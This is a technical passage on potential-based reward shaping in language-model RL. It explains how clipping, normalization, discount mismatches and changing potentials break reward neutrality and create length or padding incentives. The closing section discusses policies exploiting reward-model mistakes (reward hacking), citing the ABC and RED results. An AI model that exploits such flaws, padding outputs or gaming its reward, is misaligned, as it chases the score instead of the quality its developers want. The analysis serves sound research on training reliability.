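Neutrality depends on every reward reaching the policy at full size, but training code often changes rewards first. The simplest such change is clipping. If the code limits rewards to between −0.3 and 0.3, the rewards in the first example become 0.3, 0.3, 0 and −0.3, which add up to 0.3 instead of cancelling out. Removing negative rewards altogether is worse, because a policy would then earn 0.3 each time its potential fell from 0.6 to 0.3 and rose again, just as the simulated cyclist earned a reward on every lap.

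Normalizing the shaping rewards within a group can also bring back a length incentive. Dividing them all by the same number keeps equal totals equal, but subtracting the average reward per segment makes the totals depend on length. Suppose the prompt has a potential of 0.4, so the shaping rewards of every output add up to −0.4. If one output has four segments and another has eight, the average is −0.8 / 12, or about −0.067 per segment. Subtracting this from every segment changes the short output's total to about −0.13 and the long one's to about 0.13. Dividing the rewards at each position by a different standard deviation would also stop the intermediate potentials from cancelling.

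The shaping formula has to use the same discount factor as the returns. With a discount of 0.9 per segment and a potential of 0.6, ending the output immediately gives a shaping reward of −0.6. If the policy writes a padding segment first, it receives −0.06 for the padding (0.9 × 0.6 − 0.6) and a discounted −0.54 for ending, so the total is still −0.6. If the developer leaves the discount out of the shaping formula, the padding receives 0 and the total is −0.54, so the policy gains 0.06 by delaying the penalty. The same delay would reduce the value of a correct answer worth 1 by 0.1, so the policy would still do best to stop. A wrong answer worth 0 loses no value when delayed, so the policy gains from every padding segment it adds.

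PPO's λ can have a similar effect while the value network is inaccurate, because it shrinks the distant penalty at the end of the output far more than it shrinks nearby bonuses.

### Potentials that change during training

The classical theorem assumes a fixed potential, but many potentials come from models that developers update during training. Zhang and colleagues warn that the standard guarantee does not directly apply if the length model changes along with the policy, and they recommend freezing it. Devlin and Kudenko had proved in 2012 that a potential may change, even forever, as long as the agent uses the value each state had at the time of its visit:

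F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached s and s′. Each recorded value still appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the middle terms cancel. Suppose a partial output had a potential of 0.3 when the policy reached it, and the next one has a potential of 0.6. Both rewards are then 0.3. If the developer updates the scorer in between and recomputes the first potential as 0.5, the second reward becomes 0.1 and the total is 0.2 too low.

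The two positions can be reconciled, because Zhang and colleagues describe the limits of the original theorem, while Devlin and Kudenko extend it under a condition on how the code stores potentials. Language-model training can usually meet that condition by scoring every output in a group with the same copy of the potential and updating the copy only between batches. Grześ adds that a changing potential must also end at zero. Bahrpeyma lists stores of old experience among the places where the guarantee needs checking. Outputs scored by different copies would get different totals if they were mixed in one group.

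Published guarantees for learned potentials can also be wrong. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) examined a 2015 method that turned advice into a potential during training and supposedly left the best policy unchanged. Because that potential depended on the agent's next action as well as its state, the amount left over after cancelling could differ between actions, even if the potential was set to zero at the start. Bad advice could therefore lead the agent to a worse policy. A correction restored the guarantee, but then good advice no longer sped up learning. Behboudian and colleagues instead let the advice influence the agent's choices directly and reduced its influence to zero over time. Zhao, Cao and Hu later did much the same with turn scores for their film-trailer agent.

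### What neutrality leaves in place

Even with perfect cancellation, the theorem applies only to the best policy, and training may stop long before reaching it. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. One agent received a random potential between 0 and 50 at every step, and another received random potentials that tended to be higher further from the goal. Both eventually learned the shortest route, but more slowly than an agent without shaping. The agents had 1,000 attempts at one small maze and stored a separate value for each choice. If a language model is trained for a few hundred updates, a misleading potential might still be affecting its outputs, including their length, when training stops.

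A neutral reward also preserves every flaw in the final score. In the earlier example where the reward model adds 0.04 per segment, the best length is six segments instead of five, and neutral shaping leaves it at six. If shaping speeds up training, the policy may reach that flawed optimum sooner. Chan and colleagues warn that ABC, by raising the reward more efficiently, could also make it easier to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They saw no more exploitation than with ordinary training but had not studied it fully. In RED's question-answering results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the reward rose while GPT-4's verdict barely changed. This is consistent with such exploitation, but it could also mean that GPT-4 missed real improvements.
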